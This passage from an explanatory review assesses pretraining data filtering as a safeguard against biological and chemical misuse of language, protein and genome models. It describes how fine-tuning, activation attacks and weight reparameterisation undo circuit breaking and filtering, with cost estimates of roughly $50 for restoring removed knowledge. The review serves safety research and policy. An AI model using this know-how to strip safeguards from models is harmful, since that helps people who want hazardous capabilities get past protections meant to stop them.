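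The filtered models could still distinguish medical questions from others. Rathi and Radford trained them to refuse medical questions and answer the rest, as a developer might do for questions about weapons. The model with token removal refused new medical questions about twice as often as the unfiltered model and still answered ordinary questions. The model with document filtering refused ordinary questions almost as often as medical ones. A developer who plans to filter by document and then add refusals should check that the two work together.

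It is unclear how far these results apply to weapons. Medicine is a large subject covered all over the web, while the knowledge needed for a weapon may be in a few technical papers. Weapons knowledge could be easier to remove because there is less of it, or harder because a classifier has fewer examples to learn from. Glarou and Jaggi also used medicine, with models of up to about 1 billion parameters, so their work does not settle the question either.

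### Why Anthropic did not adopt filtering

In 2026 Jerry Wei, who works on safeguards at Anthropic, explained on X why the company had decided against relying on filtering to prevent people from misusing its models for chemical and biological weapons. Wei acknowledged the appeal of a model that could not help with weapons even if someone got past its refusals or stole its weights.

But Wei wrote that removing only the most specific material, such as text directly about these weapons, had relatively small effects on what the models could do. Removing more had mixed results. Wei thought further research could improve on this, but that a filter broad enough to work would probably remove so much biology and chemistry that the models would be much less useful to scientists. Wei also expected filtering to matter less as models get better at doing their own research with tools. Anthropic preferred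 classifiers that screen what users ask and what the model answers.

Kyle O'Brien, who led *Deep Ignorance*, replied in a personal capacity that people should see more evidence before changing their minds in either direction. Wei had given no figures, so O'Brien asked for the details that would make the claim possible to assess:

- how much hazardous knowledge fell compared with an unfiltered model, and how much neighbouring harmless knowledge fell with it;
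- whether Anthropic had used a simple word list or a more careful filter with several stages;
- whether it had replaced the removed documents with harmless ones on related subjects, or trained the model on more safe material afterwards;
- whether it had used textbook-style questions or realistic tasks designed by experts;
- whether it had run the experiments at all, or extrapolated from simpler ones.

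O'Brien considered the question about replacement documents especially important. In the *Deep Ignorance* project, replacing the flagged documents with general biology documents had prevented most of the damage to harmless knowledge.

Anthropic's published experiment and Wei's account may agree more than they seem to. Chen and colleagues reported a 33% reduction, but someone deciding whether to release a model might call the same result, a drop from 33.7% to 30.8%, a relatively small effect. Nobody outside Anthropic can tell whether Wei meant these results or later ones on larger models.

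The disagreement with *Deep Ignorance* could also come from the breadth of the filters. Its word list removed more than 8% of the pretraining documents, which Wei might count as broad filtering. The filtering may have seemed to do little damage to harmless knowledge because of how that knowledge was tested. *Deep Ignorance* tested harmless biology with high-school and college questions, and left out MMLU's virology and medical genetics questions because they overlap with WMDP-Bio. This is a sensible way to separate harmless knowledge from hazardous knowledge, but it could miss losses in virology, which a virologist would notice first.

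Chen and colleagues likewise found that, among harmless subjects, filtering too aggressively lowered performance most in chemistry and biology. They also tested with exam questions. A model could retain its knowledge of college biology and still be much less useful in a research laboratory, and no published comparison has tested for that.

To reduce the conflict, O'Brien suggested that a developer could train a filtered model for general use, then continue training a copy on the removed material and offer that copy only to registered scientists. Rathi and Radford likewise suggest keeping a fully capable version for trusted users. The developer of an open-weight model could publish the filtered version and keep the other on its own servers, but scientists would then lose the privacy and control that make open weights useful to them.

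Wei's conclusion applies less directly to open-weight models, because a developer that publishes weights cannot choose classifiers over filtering, as Anthropic could. Filtering may therefore be worth adopting for these models even if it is only moderately effective. But if Wei's finding about narrow filters is correct, it would be a bigger problem for open-weight models, because no other safeguard would make up for what the filter missed.

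### What developers have reported since

Someone discussing Wei's post reported that Anthropic had already filtered some weapons-related data for Claude Opus 4, hoping to keep the model below the threshold at which the company requires stricter safeguards. Anthropic's *System Card* (2025) for the model describes the training data too generally to confirm this. It lists "several data cleaning and filtering methods", including deduplication and classification, but not the subjects the classifiers detected. O'Brien and colleagues include the card among the imprecise public statements they reviewed.

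According to the card, Anthropic could not rule out that Claude Opus 4 had crossed the threshold, so it applied the stricter safeguards as a precaution. If Anthropic filtered the data, the filter did not remove enough for the company to be confident that the model was below the threshold. For a much later model, Claude Sonnet 5.5, Anthropic again mentions only "several data cleaning and filtering methods".

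Other developers use "harmful content" to mean something different from weapons information. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) lists "pretraining data filtering for harmful content" as part of the safety work on a language model called Beam. The filters it describes removed duplicates, personal data, and sexual or otherwise unsuitable material. Filters aimed at individual harms are left to future work. A reader who saw only the quoted phrase might assume that the developers had removed text about hazardous biology.

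Filtering works better on some kinds of content than on others. O'Brien and colleagues discuss two studies in which researchers filtered toxic and otherwise harmful text out of the training data, then trained the models to behave safely. Some of the filtered models were easier to manipulate through prompts than unfiltered ones. O'Brien and colleagues suspect that filtering works for precise facts, which a model can learn only from a small set of documents, but not for tendencies such as rudeness or a willingness to comply with harmful requests, which don't depend on rare knowledge.

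### What WMDP scores leave out

While trying to improve on filtering, O'Brien and colleagues found evidence that WMDP-Bio can be unreliable. They had Claude 3.7 Sonnet rewrite the hazardous-biology papers with false information, hoping that a model trained on the results would be harder to teach the truth. Filtered models fine-tuned on the false papers often scored higher on WMDP-Bio, even though false papers shouldn't teach a model true facts. The researchers suspect that training on text full of biological terms made the models better at picking out plausible answers. A rise of a few points on WMDP-Bio may therefore not mean that a model has gained hazardous knowledge.

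High scores are also hard to interpret in models that have no unfiltered version to compare them with. The *Code World Model Preparedness Report* (2026) gives WMDP biology scores of 86.3% for OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b and 86.4% for Llama 4 Maverick, even though OpenAI had filtered gpt-oss-120b's pretraining data for hazardous biology. The filter might have missed a lot, or it might have removed dangerous details that WMDP-Bio does not cover. The model might also have worked out answers it had not memorised, or have seen the questions in training, since they have been public since 2024. The score does show that a model trained on filtered data can still answer most of the questions that researchers use to measure hazardous knowledge.

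There is hardly any evidence on how filtering affects knowledge of chemistry specifically. Bengio and colleagues call filtering effective against "some undesired capabilities", but no published comparison shows that these include chemical weapons. O'Brien and colleagues studied only biology, and trained their classifier to treat documents about chemistry and hacking as harmless. Chen and colleagues filtered for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons together and reported a single WMDP score for all of them. WMDP has no separate section on radiological or nuclear weapons, so the score provides little evidence about half of what the filter was meant to remove.

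The chemistry questions are also too few to reveal small effects. WMDP has 3,668 questions, according to *Exploration Hacking* (2026), and only 408 are about chemistry. In the *Code World Model* comparison, the chemistry scores have margins of error of more than four points in either direction, so a drop of 2.9 points between two models would be indistinguishable from chance unless researchers compared the models' answers question by question.

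None of these studies measured whether filtering makes a model less helpful to someone trying to cause harm. Researchers can test this in a trial by giving participants a harmless task that resembles part of a dangerous one and comparing those who use a model with those who do not. Anthropic ran such trials before releasing its Claude models, and reported that Claude Sonnet 3.7 had given participants some help. To measure the effect of a filter, researchers would have to give one group a filtered model and another group an otherwise identical model trained on unfiltered data.

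The published pairs of filtered and unfiltered models are too weak for such a trial. A model with 6.9 billion parameters and no assistant training would give little practical help with or without filtering, so the trial would probably find no difference. Researchers would need a pair in which the unfiltered model is capable enough to help. Training such a pair would cost far more than the *Deep Ignorance* experiments did, and the companies that could most easily afford it have not published such a comparison.

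## How much retraining restores the knowledge

Anyone who downloads a filtered model can train it on the material its developer removed. Filtering can't prevent this, but it can make retraining slower, more expensive or dependent on documents that are hard to find. O'Brien and colleagues call this tamper resistance. They count a filtered model as resistant if it still scores below the unfiltered model on WMDP-Bio after attempts to retrain it.

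### Choosing a unit

Researchers often report tamper resistance in training steps. But a single step can use one example or more than a hundred, so two tests with the same number of steps may use very different amounts of data. Among the earlier tests that O'Brien and colleagues list, Łucki and colleagues ran 3,000 steps with one example in each, while Tamirisa and colleagues ran 500 steps with up to 128 in each. The second test had one-sixth as many steps but could have used about 21 times as many examples.

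Counting tokens avoids this problem. But each token takes more computing in a larger model, roughly according to the formula

computing = 6 × parameters × tokens

where computing is the number of arithmetic operations. Dividing this by the speed of a chip gives the number of chip-hours, and multiplying those by the rental price gives the cost in money. That cost still leaves out the time and expertise it takes to collect suitable documents and run the training.

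Any figure for recovery also depends on what counts as recovery. Rosati, Carbo and colleagues (2026), in *Removing Information Content Does Not Certify Tamper Resistance in Open-Weight Models*, define recovery time as the smallest number of updates t for which

loss after t updates ≤ ε

where ε is a threshold the researcher chooses. For a filtered model, the obvious threshold is the performance of its unfiltered twin, but that could mean the twin as released or the twin after the same extra training. Matching the retrained twin is harder, because the extra training usually improves that model too. A filtered model that matches the released twin has regained what the filter took away. If it still trails the retrained twin, a person who wants hazardous help would do better to start from an unfiltered model, provided one is available.

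Recovery time also depends on the retraining method. Rosati and colleagues point out that a guarantee would have to hold for the fastest method anyone could use. An experiment covers only the methods the researchers tried.

### Ten thousand steps on biology papers

O'Brien and colleagues retrained their filtered models, the unfiltered model, and copies of the unfiltered model with post-training safeguards. One safeguard was circuit breaking, which disrupts a model's internal activity on hazardous subjects. Some copies also had latent adversarial training, which trains a model to behave safely even when researchers disturb its internal activity to provoke unwanted behaviour.

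The researchers trained each model on two passes through WMDP's collection of hazardous-biology papers, a total of 305 million tokens over about 10,000 steps. Of the four runs per model, two adjusted all the weights and two trained only a small set of added weights, which takes less memory. The test was demanding because WMDP's questions came from the same collection.

The test was also larger than earlier ones. By the researchers' own list, it used about three times as many training steps as any earlier test, two and a half times as many examples counting repeats, and one and a half times as many distinct examples.

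According to O'Brien and colleagues, a small amount of fine-tuning undid circuit breaking and returned the model's scores to the unfiltered level. The filtered models improved much more slowly, and the researchers describe filtering as more than ten times as resistant as post-training safeguards. That figure is based on comparing a 10,000-step run, which the filtered models withstood, with the few hundred steps or fewer that usually undo post-training safeguards, so it is not a ratio between two measured recovery times.

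Filtering protected less well against an attack that alters the model's internal activity while it answers, without changing its weights. The attack produced a surprisingly large rise in the filtered models' scores on multiple-choice questions, but did not work on the fill-in test. O'Brien and colleagues suspect the models learned a general trick for answering multiple-choice questions. Adding circuit breaking to the filtered models made this attack less effective, but improved their resistance to fine-tuning only slightly, if at all.

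### Whether the filtered models caught up

A later paper, *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* (Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues, 2026), describes the result of the 10,000-step test differently, saying that it takes up to 10,000 steps to recover the performance lost through filtering. A reader could easily conclude that the filtered models had caught up by the end of the test. Several of the paper's authors work at the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that also took part in the original study.

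In their plain-language account of the test, O'Brien and colleagues write that retraining raised every model's score, but that the filtered models were "still noticeably worse" than the unfiltered one. In the paper, they claim resistance to retraining for up to 10,000 steps and do not name a step at which a filtered model caught up, so that figure is the length of the test and does not measure recovery time.

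The two descriptions might both be accurate if they use different thresholds. The unfiltered model also improved during the test, so a filtered model could have reached the unfiltered model's original score and still been behind its new one. But O'Brien and colleagues do not report a recovery time for either threshold.

Some of the improvement may not have come from hazardous knowledge, because training filtered models on deliberately false biology papers also often raised their WMDP-Bio scores.

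### A change that speeds up relearning

Rosati and colleagues retested the strongly filtered model and the unfiltered one to find out whether the filtered model relearned slowly because it lacked knowledge or because of the particular form its weights took. Different weights can produce exactly the same behaviour. For example, if a model multiplies two of its weights together, doubling one and halving the other leaves the result unchanged. But training adjusts each weight separately, so it can progress faster from one set of weights than from another that behaves identically.

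The researchers trained each model on WMDP-Bio for 293 updates, repeating every run three times, and tested it on the training questions and on held-out questions. They also tried versions of both models whose weights they had changed, using no data or extra training, without affecting the answers.

| Model | Updates to reach 60% on training questions | Final score, training questions | Final score, held-out questions |
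|---|---|---|---|
| Unfiltered, as released | 125 | 68.9% | 60.0% |
| Unfiltered, changed to learn slowly | 225 | 61.5% | 42.7% |
| Filtered, as released | 150 | 58.5% | 45.3% |
| Filtered, changed to learn quickly | 125 | 69.3% | 54.0% |

After retraining, the released filtered model scored almost 15 points below the unfiltered one on held-out questions. Changing the filtered model's weights before retraining cut the gap to six points, which might be chance given how much the three runs varied. The researchers could also make the unfiltered model look resistant to retraining without removing anything from its training data. Its slowed version learned more slowly than the released filtered model.

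Rosati and colleagues' results do not support so strong a conclusion as theirs, which is that the earlier evidence of resistance was an artifact of how the weights represented the model, and that filtering may add little or no resistance. They ran 293 updates, while O'Brien and colleagues ran about 10,000. In the main comparison, only the filtered model had the benefit of the change. The two models drew level on the training questions, but those scores partly measure memorisation, and the held-out scores are a better guide to knowledge.

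The retest reveals a weakness in the original evidence. O'Brien and colleagues tested the models in the form they released, but someone trying to misuse a model could modify it first. The modified filtered model scored 54.0% on held-out questions, slightly above the unfiltered model's 52.8% on all of WMDP-Bio before any retraining. If the held-out questions are typical, fewer than 300 updates were enough to match the unfiltered model's original score. But the unfiltered model gained about seven points from the same training, so some of the filtered model's gain probably came from learning how the test works.

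Rosati and colleagues also prove that a lack of information about a subject cannot guarantee slow relearning. Consider a tiny model that receives a number X, either 1 or −1, and answers aX, where a is its only weight. The correct answer is X. If a is 0, the model always answers 0, so its answers contain no information about the correct one. Its loss is

½(a − 1)²

and a single training step of size 1 moves a from 0 to 1, after which every answer is correct. The model relearns at once because it already had everything the task required except the right value for one weight. A language model is vastly more complicated, but it might similarly have learned most of what a hazardous task requires from harmless text.

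The order of the training data can also matter. Rosati and colleagues found that a language model with 160 million parameters tended to relearn material faster if that material had first appeared late in training. If this holds for larger models, a hazardous paper left in the mid-training data may do more harm than one left in the early pretraining data.

### A much smaller advantage in medicine

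Rathi and Radford did measure full recovery, by training their filtered models on medical papers until each could predict such text as well as the unfiltered model could. They used the training settings that got each model there fastest. For comparison, they applied an unlearning method called RMU to an unfiltered model. RMU trains a finished model so that text on the unwanted subject produces meaningless internal activity, while activity on other text stays about the same.

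With 1.8 billion parameters, the RMU model needed the least retraining. The filtered models needed more by the following factors:

| Method | Tokens needed to match the unfiltered model |
|---|---|
| RMU | 1 |
| Document filtering | 1.5 times as many |
| Token filtering with loss masking | 3 times as many |
| Token filtering with removal | 13 times as many |

Rathi and Radford describe filtering as ten times more robust than unlearning, which fits token removal but not document filtering. Maiwald and colleagues cite Rathi and Radford's study and *Deep Ignorance* as evidence that undoing filtering takes "orders of magnitude" more computing than undoing post-training safeguards. Rathi and Radford's figures do not support that claim for document filtering, the method O'Brien and colleagues used in *Deep Ignorance*.

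One likely reason for the smaller advantage is that Rathi and Radford kept retraining until recovery was complete. The RMU model started with a much higher loss on medical text than the filtered models. Its loss fell steeply almost as soon as retraining began, while theirs fell gradually, but closing the last part of the gap may have taken most of its retraining tokens. If the researchers had stopped at partial recovery, RMU would probably have looked much weaker. O'Brien and colleagues tracked scores over a run of fixed length, which makes an early collapse like that of circuit breaking very easy to see.

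The filters also differed in strictness. O'Brien and colleagues chose to remove too much rather than too little, while Rathi and Radford set their classifier to balance missed documents against harmless ones removed. Rathi and Radford's document filter also left medical sentences in documents that were mostly about something else. Token removal took those sentences out, and the resulting model needed almost nine times as many retraining tokens to recover the knowledge as the document-filtered model did. Small amounts of leftover text may therefore make relearning much easier.

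The models also had to relearn different things. Predicting the text of medical papers depends partly on vocabulary and style, which a model can learn from almost any paper. A WMDP-Bio question may depend on a single fact that appears in only a few papers, so scores on those questions could take longer to recover than loss does.

Model size could also explain some of the difference. Rathi and Radford found that RMU lost its effect faster than filtering as models grew, so document filtering might have outperformed RMU by more at 6.9 billion parameters. The two studies also compared filtering with different methods, RMU in one and circuit breaking in the other. Neither study varied these factors one at a time, so their relative importance is unknown.

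A developer can also make relearning harder by combining filtering with another method. Glarou and Jaggi filtered the data and also weakened the model's medical knowledge during pretraining. They report that, at 1 billion parameters, this model needed more than 20 times as many tokens of medical papers as a model with filtering alone to match the unfiltered model's loss. This ratio is useful for choosing between methods, but it doesn't measure how hard either model is to retrain in absolute terms.

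### What $50 buys

Maiwald and colleagues estimated what it would cost to repeat the fine-tuning in *Deep Ignorance*. O'Brien and colleagues had reported about 17 hours on two Nvidia H200 chips, which Maiwald and colleagues take to cover all four runs:

2 chips × 17 hours ÷ 4 runs = 8.5 chip-hours per run

They round this up to 10 hours and assume a price of $5 an hour, which gives $50. They therefore write that reversing the filter would cost less than $100.

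The computation required supports the figure of 8.5 chip-hours per run, though the original wording could also mean that each run took 17 hours, which would raise the price to $170. Training 6.9 billion parameters on 305 million tokens takes about 1.3 × 10¹⁹ operations. An H200 would finish in 8.5 hours at about 40% of its maximum speed, which is ordinary for this kind of work.

The estimate covers one retraining run, after which the filtered models still trailed the unfiltered one. Catching up completely might take more retraining than that, though a better method might reduce the amount needed.

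The same run looks very different from one unit to the next:

| Unit | One fine-tuning run | Comparison |
|---|---|---|
| Steps | About 10,000 | A few hundred or fewer to undo most post-training safeguards |
| Tokens | 305 million | 550 billion to train the model |
| Chip-hours | About 8.5 | About 15,600 to train the model |
| Cost at $5 an hour | About $43, or $50 after rounding up | About $78,000 to train the model |
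| Documents | 24,453 papers chosen by experts | Over $200,000 to make all the WMDP datasets and tests |

Filtering can therefore be ten times more resistant than another safeguard and still cost less than $100 to undo. If circuit breaking fails after a tenth as many steps as filtering, undoing it costs about $5 instead of $50. The extra $45 will not deter anyone who already has the documents and knows how to train a model. Even a further 20-fold increase, like the one Glarou and Jaggi report, would only raise the cost to $1,000.

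O'Brien and colleagues accept that 10,000 steps is not much in absolute terms. Anyone able to run 100 steps almost certainly has the chips, code and expertise to run several thousand more at little extra cost.

The number of retraining steps may be more useful as evidence of what a model knows. If an ability returns after a few dozen steps, the model probably still had it and the safeguard was hiding it, while slow improvement suggests that the model is learning something new. The retest by Rosati and colleagues weakens this inference, though, because they slowed relearning in a model that had trained on the hazardous papers.

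### When finding the documents is the hard part

The $50 estimate assumes that someone already has suitable documents, as Maiwald and colleagues acknowledge. They add that some people may not know how to fine-tune a language model. O'Brien and colleagues think that obtaining documents could be a much bigger obstacle than computing. They cite the $200,000 it cost to create WMDP, and suggest that collecting good fine-tuning data might cost tens of thousands of dollars and need significant help from experts.

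The $200,000 is too high an estimate for the biology papers alone, because it also covered the work on other subjects and the test questions. The papers came from PubMed, a public database of biomedical research, so the main difficulty was knowing which ones to choose. An expert could do that far more easily than a novice.

The best argument that filtering helps, even though retraining costs so little, is that novices have the most to gain from a knowledgeable model and are the least able to pick out the documents that would restore its knowledge.

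The barrier is much weaker if people share their work. Once an expert has assembled a good collection of documents, anyone who obtains a copy can skip that step, which is the hardest. If the expert uploads a retrained model, other people need neither the documents nor the skill to train it. A developer could also make retraining easier by accident if it publishes the documents its filter removed, since they are a ready-made training set for restoring the knowledge. O'Brien and colleagues withheld the documents they removed as a precaution.

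Dangerous information should be harder to collect than WMDP's papers, which are fairly harmless. Some of it may be unpublished, and people without specialist training might not recognise it. This difficulty would make filtering more durable in practice than the fine-tuning tests suggest. But a model might need far fewer documents to regain the knowledge, because a few precise ones could matter more than thousands of loosely related papers. O'Brien and colleagues write that nobody yet understands how the effort of collecting hazardous documents relates to what a model gains from them.

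How much retraining is needed also depends on the subject. Most of the viral sequences that developers remove from protein models are in public databases, which helps explain why Maiwald and colleagues could restore performance for less than $80 even in their largest model. With a language model, a person who has the right documents could also include them with a question instead of retraining the model.

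### Harmless fine-tuning

Most people who fine-tune open-weight models have no interest in weapons. They might be training a model on company records or adapting it to a new language. Such fine-tuning can accidentally undo a post-training safeguard, and people who want to misuse a model can use the same method deliberately, without any hazardous documents.

O'Brien and colleagues repeated their fine-tuning with Wikipedia articles in place of the biology papers. Circuit breaking quickly stopped working, with or without latent adversarial training, but the filtered models' WMDP-Bio scores did not change. Ordinary text can apparently restore knowledge that is still in the weights, but it cannot supply knowledge the model never acquired. This is a clear advantage for filtering, regardless of how much anyone spends on computing.

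Wikipedia articles are a fairly easy test, however. A hospital or drug company might fine-tune a model on thousands of harmless biomedical papers, which are much more like the text the filter removed. The Wikipedia result does not show how much hazardous knowledge, if any, that fine-tuning would restore.

The advantage also depends on what the developer filtered out. O'Brien and colleagues tested two 1.7-billion-parameter models from another research group, one of which had been trained on data filtered to remove toxic and other harmful text. They fine-tuned both models to comply with harmful requests, using 3,900 examples over 1,218 steps. The filtered model was only slightly more resistant than the unfiltered one. A developer who has filtered out this kind of text can't rely on the biology results as evidence that the effect will survive fine-tuning.

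### Larger models

The largest filtered language models in these tests have 6.9 billion parameters, far fewer than the leading open-weight models. It is hard to predict how much retraining larger ones would need, because size has two opposing effects. Larger models learn more from each example, which should make retraining faster. But unfiltered models also gain more from size than filtered ones do, so retraining has a larger gap to close.

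Rathi and Radford found that larger models needed less fine-tuning to recover the knowledge, measured as a proportion of pretraining compute. The absolute amount could still have risen, because their larger models used far more compute in pretraining. Maiwald and colleagues found that in protein models even the proportion rose with size. The two results are difficult to compare because Maiwald and colleagues trained all their models on the same number of tokens, whereas Rathi and Radford trained larger models on more.

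If a larger model needed the same 305 million tokens, the compute formula implies that the cost of retraining would rise roughly in proportion to the number of parameters. A run that costs $50 at 6.9 billion parameters would cost about $500 at 69 billion and $5,000 at 690 billion. Many of the largest models use only some of their parameters for each token, which would lower these figures, but training them requires many chips working together, which takes more skill to arrange. Even if the largest model needed ten times as many tokens, retraining it would cost about $50,000, a tiny fraction of the cost of training such a model from scratch.

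Developers can also learn what a large model can do after retraining by fine-tuning it before release, as OpenAI did with gpt-oss-120b. But unless they retrain an unfiltered version of the model in the same way, they cannot tell whether filtering caused a low score.

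## Protein and genome models

Protein and genome models are AI models that learn biology from molecular sequences instead of from text about molecules. A protein is a chain of amino acids, and biologists write it as a string of letters from an alphabet of 20. DNA is a chain of nucleotides, written with four letters. The models train on huge collections of these strings much as a language model trains on text, by predicting hidden letters or the next letter.

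Natural selection removes most damaging mutations, so most sequences found in nature work. A model that predicts them well has therefore learned much about what genes and proteins need to function. If it assigns a much lower probability to a mutated sequence than to the original, the mutation is probably harmful. Evo 2, a genome model from the non-profit Arc Institute and its partners, can identify disease-causing mutations this way. Arc Institute's *AI can now model and design the genetic code* (2025) reports an accuracy of over 90% on variants of BRCA1, a gene linked to breast cancer.

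These models can also write new sequences. Biohub's *ESM3* describes using the protein model of that name to design a fluorescent protein whose sequence is only 58% similar to that of the closest known one. In August 2026, Kovac reported in *AI just created a virus not found in nature* that Evo 2's designs for a virus that kills the bacterium *E. coli* had exceeded expectations in laboratory tests. Such viruses, called bacteriophages, might help treat infections that antibiotics no longer cure. But some scientists worry that people could misuse the same technique, and the obvious fear is a model that is equally good at designing viruses that infect people.

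### Why these models are open and filtered

Developers usually publish the weights of these models. Maiwald and colleagues point out that the models are smaller than the leading general-purpose models, and so easier to train, share and modify. Arc Institute says other scientists can build their own applications on Evo 2. It released the model's training code and data as well as the weights, so outsiders can examine the data it was trained on, which they cannot do with most open-weight language models.

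Filtering has become the standard safeguard, partly because there are few alternatives. Refusal training makes little sense for a model that completes sequences instead of conversing with users. Filtering is also easier than with web text because sequence databases have organism labels.

In *Genome modeling and design across all domains of life with Evo 2*, Brixi, Durrant and colleagues explain that they excluded the genomes of viruses that infect eukaryotes (organisms whose cells have a nucleus, including animals, plants and fungi) but kept those of bacteriophages. Arc Institute's announcement describes the exclusion more broadly, as covering "pathogens that infect humans and other complex organisms", but the paper describes removing only viruses. Bacterial genomes stayed in the training data, and the developers tested the model on species including the bacterium that causes tuberculosis.

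The developers of ESM3-open, the published version of ESM3, filtered out a different set of data. Black, Hanke and colleagues (2025), in *Open-weight genome language model safeguards*, quote them as saying that they removed sequences unique to viruses, as well as viral and non-viral sequences from an official US list of dangerous organisms and toxins. The *Model Card for esm3-sm-open-v1* is less exact, and mentions the removal of "data related to viruses" and of "some proteins" from organisms on the list. ESM3 also accepts descriptions of a protein's function as prompts, and the developers filtered potentially harmful keywords out of that part of the model. Anyone with the weights might be able to restore those keywords, so this measure is more like training a model to refuse requests than removing knowledge from it.

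### What the developers measured

Brixi and colleagues checked their filter in three ways. They first measured perplexity, *e* raised to the power of the model's average loss. Lower is better, and guessing evenly among DNA's four letters gives a perplexity of 4. Evo 2's perplexity was high on viruses that infect eukaryotes. They then compared the model's predictions with laboratory measurements of how well mutated proteins from human viruses work, and found no correlation. Finally, they tried to make Evo 2 generate proteins of human viruses, and the results were effectively random.

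The lack of any correlation is good evidence that Evo 2 learned little about viral proteins, because it did well on the same kind of test with bacterial and human proteins. But the developers did not train an unfiltered Evo 2 for comparison, and viral proteins may be harder for any model to predict. They also warned that further training for a specific task might get around the filter.

Maiwald and colleagues report that the developers of ESM3-open found filtering made the model substantially worse at predicting the effects of mutations in viral proteins but hardly affected its predictions for other proteins.

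Both sets of results concern what the models predict or generate. In *Best Practices for Biorisk Evaluations on Open-Weight Bio-Foundation Models*, Boyi Wei, Zora Che and colleagues (2025) also examined the internal activity that a sequence produces in genome models. They fitted very simple statistical models to this activity and found signs that it may already contain information relevant to misuse. They also found that further training could quickly restore some of the excluded knowledge, for example when a model generalised from one species to another in the same genus. A developer who tests only a model's output could miss both problems.

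### ESM-2 with and without viruses

The October 2026 study by Maiwald and colleagues, some of whom work at the UK AI Security Institute, provides the comparison that Evo 2 lacks. They trained protein models from scratch at five sizes (8 million, 35 million, 150 million, 650 million and 3 billion parameters), using the design of ESM-2, a widely used open model. At each size, they trained one model on the full collection of about 49.5 million protein sequences and the others on filtered versions of it. Every model trained on about 315 billion tokens, each one amino acid.

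The filters are nested, so each one removes everything that the narrower ones remove:

| Filter | What it removes | Sequences removed | Share of collection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tier 0 | All viral proteins and their close relatives | 2,363,337 | 4.77% |
| Tier 1 | All viral proteins | 434,907 | 0.88% |
| Tier 2 | Proteins of virus families that infect eukaryotes | 130,503 | 0.26% |
| Tier 3 | Proteins of virus families that infect humans | 55,929 | 0.11% |

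Tier 0 is by far the largest because many proteins in other organisms resemble viral ones. The database does not label these proteins as viral, so the researchers had to find them by comparing sequences. For the 3-billion-parameter models, which are the most expensive to train, they used only the two broadest filters.

They tested the models on three tasks. The first was the training task itself, predicting a hidden amino acid from the rest of the protein. The second was predicting which mutations damage a protein. The model's score for a mutation is

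score = log p(new amino acid) − log p(original amino acid)

where p is the probability that the model gives each amino acid when that position is hidden. The researchers compared these scores with 217 sets of laboratory measurements, 31 of them on viral proteins. They used Spearman's rank correlation, which compares two orderings of the same *n* items:

ρ = 1 − 6Σd² / (n(n² − 1))

Here d is the difference between an item's positions in the two orderings. ρ is 1 for identical orderings and about 0 for unrelated ones. If a model ranked four mutations correctly except for swapping two neighbours, Σd² would be 2 and ρ would be 0.8.

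The third task was to work out which distant parts of a protein touch when the chain folds. The researchers left the model's weights unchanged and fitted a simple statistical model to its internal activity. This tests whether the model contains useful information, even if its ordinary predictions do not reveal it.

### A larger effect in larger models

For the largest model, removing all viral proteins lowered the average rank correlation on viral mutations by 0.124. The drop was 0.068 at 650 million parameters, and there was no statistically significant drop at smaller sizes.

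The effect grew because the unfiltered models improved much more on viral proteins as they got larger than the filtered ones did. From 8 million to 3 billion parameters, the unfiltered model's correlation on viral mutations rose by 0.196 and the filtered model's by 0.071. On non-viral mutations, the two rose by almost the same amount, 0.232 and 0.231. Rathi and Radford had found the same pattern with medical text.

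Filtering made every size of model worse at predicting hidden amino acids in viral proteins, and changed the loss on other proteins by no more than 0.008. On the folding task, the largest model's precision fell by 2.8 percentage points for viral proteins. It rose by 0.6 points for non-viral proteins, perhaps because they made up more of the model's training.

A broad filter raised the loss on viral proteins only moderately more than a narrow one. At 650 million parameters, the broad filter (tier 0) removed 42 times as many sequences as the narrow one (tier 3), but raised the loss by 0.161 instead of 0.102, or about 17% instead of 11% in perplexity. The added benefit of broad filtering grew with model size, and even tier 0 had almost no effect on non-viral proteins.

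Broad filtering can still remove useful abilities. The study treats all viral proteins as part of the forget domain, so every loss of ability there counts as a success. But Black and colleagues point out that models that are good at virus-related tasks could help design vaccines, especially in a pandemic.

### Most of the loss was in one family

The largest model's loss of ability to predict hidden amino acids differed greatly between virus families, which averages over all viruses don't show. Among the families with enough test sequences to measure, retroviruses, the family that includes HIV, accounted for about 77.5% of the total loss.

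On mutations, the average drop for retroviruses was 0.342. They supplied only six of the 31 sets of viral measurements but, by the figures that Maiwald and colleagues give, just over half of the total loss:

(6 × 0.342) / (31 × 0.124) = 2.05 / 3.84 = 0.53

The average drop for the other 25 sets was about 0.07. Retroviruses were also the only family for which the researchers could be confident that filtering had worsened mutation predictions. The drop was 0.294 for the family that includes dengue and Zika, but that figure comes from three sets of measurements, which is too few to rule out chance. The drop for the influenza family, which had nine sets, was 0.018.

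The likely explanation is that a filter can remove only what the model would otherwise have learned. The unfiltered models did much better on retroviruses than on any other viral family. At 3 billion parameters, the loss was 1.05 for retroviruses and 1.64 for the next-best family, or perplexities of about 2.9 and 5.2 out of a possible 20. Across families, filtering tended to reduce performance more where the unfiltered models had done better.

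A developer could truthfully report that filtering lowered this model's viral performance by 0.124, but that figure would mislead readers about the filter's effect on influenza, a family that has caused pandemics. The influenza result does not show that the filtered model was dangerous either, since the unfiltered model may also have performed poorly on that family. A developer would need to report both models' scores for each family.

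Filtering also did more harm to predictions of how well a viral protein functions than to predictions of whether it stays stable. Stability probably depends on physical rules that apply to all proteins, which a model can learn from non-viral proteins.

### What full recovery cost

Maiwald and colleagues then retrained the filtered models on the viral proteins they had removed. They count a model as recovered once it matches the unfiltered model of the same size. They tested only at intervals, so they report recovery as a range between two tests.

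The most expensive case was restoring the largest model's ability to predict hidden amino acids in viral proteins. It took between 14 and 24 exaFLOPs, where one exaFLOP is 10¹⁸ arithmetic operations. An Nvidia H100 chip can perform at most 989 × 10¹² operations a second at the precision used. The researchers assume that training achieves 34% of this, so in one hour a chip performs

989 × 10¹² × 0.34 × 3,600 = 1.21 × 10¹⁸ operations

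or 1.21 exaFLOPs. Dividing 14 and 24 by 1.21 gives about 12 and 20 H100-hours. At $4 an hour, the retraining costs $47 to $79, working from the unrounded amounts of computing.

The same conversion gives the costs for the other models:

| Parameters | Computing to recover prediction of hidden amino acids | Cost | Computing to recover prediction of mutation effects | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 million and 35 million | Under 0.04 exaFLOPs | Under $0.15 | Under 0.15 exaFLOPs | Under $0.50 |
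| 150 million | 0.29–0.44 | $1–$1.50 | Under 0.15 | Under $0.50 |
| 650 million | 4.1–4.6 | $14–$15 | 0.6–1.2 | $2–$4 |
| 3 billion | 14–24 | $47–$79 | 4.8–7.1 | $16–$23 |

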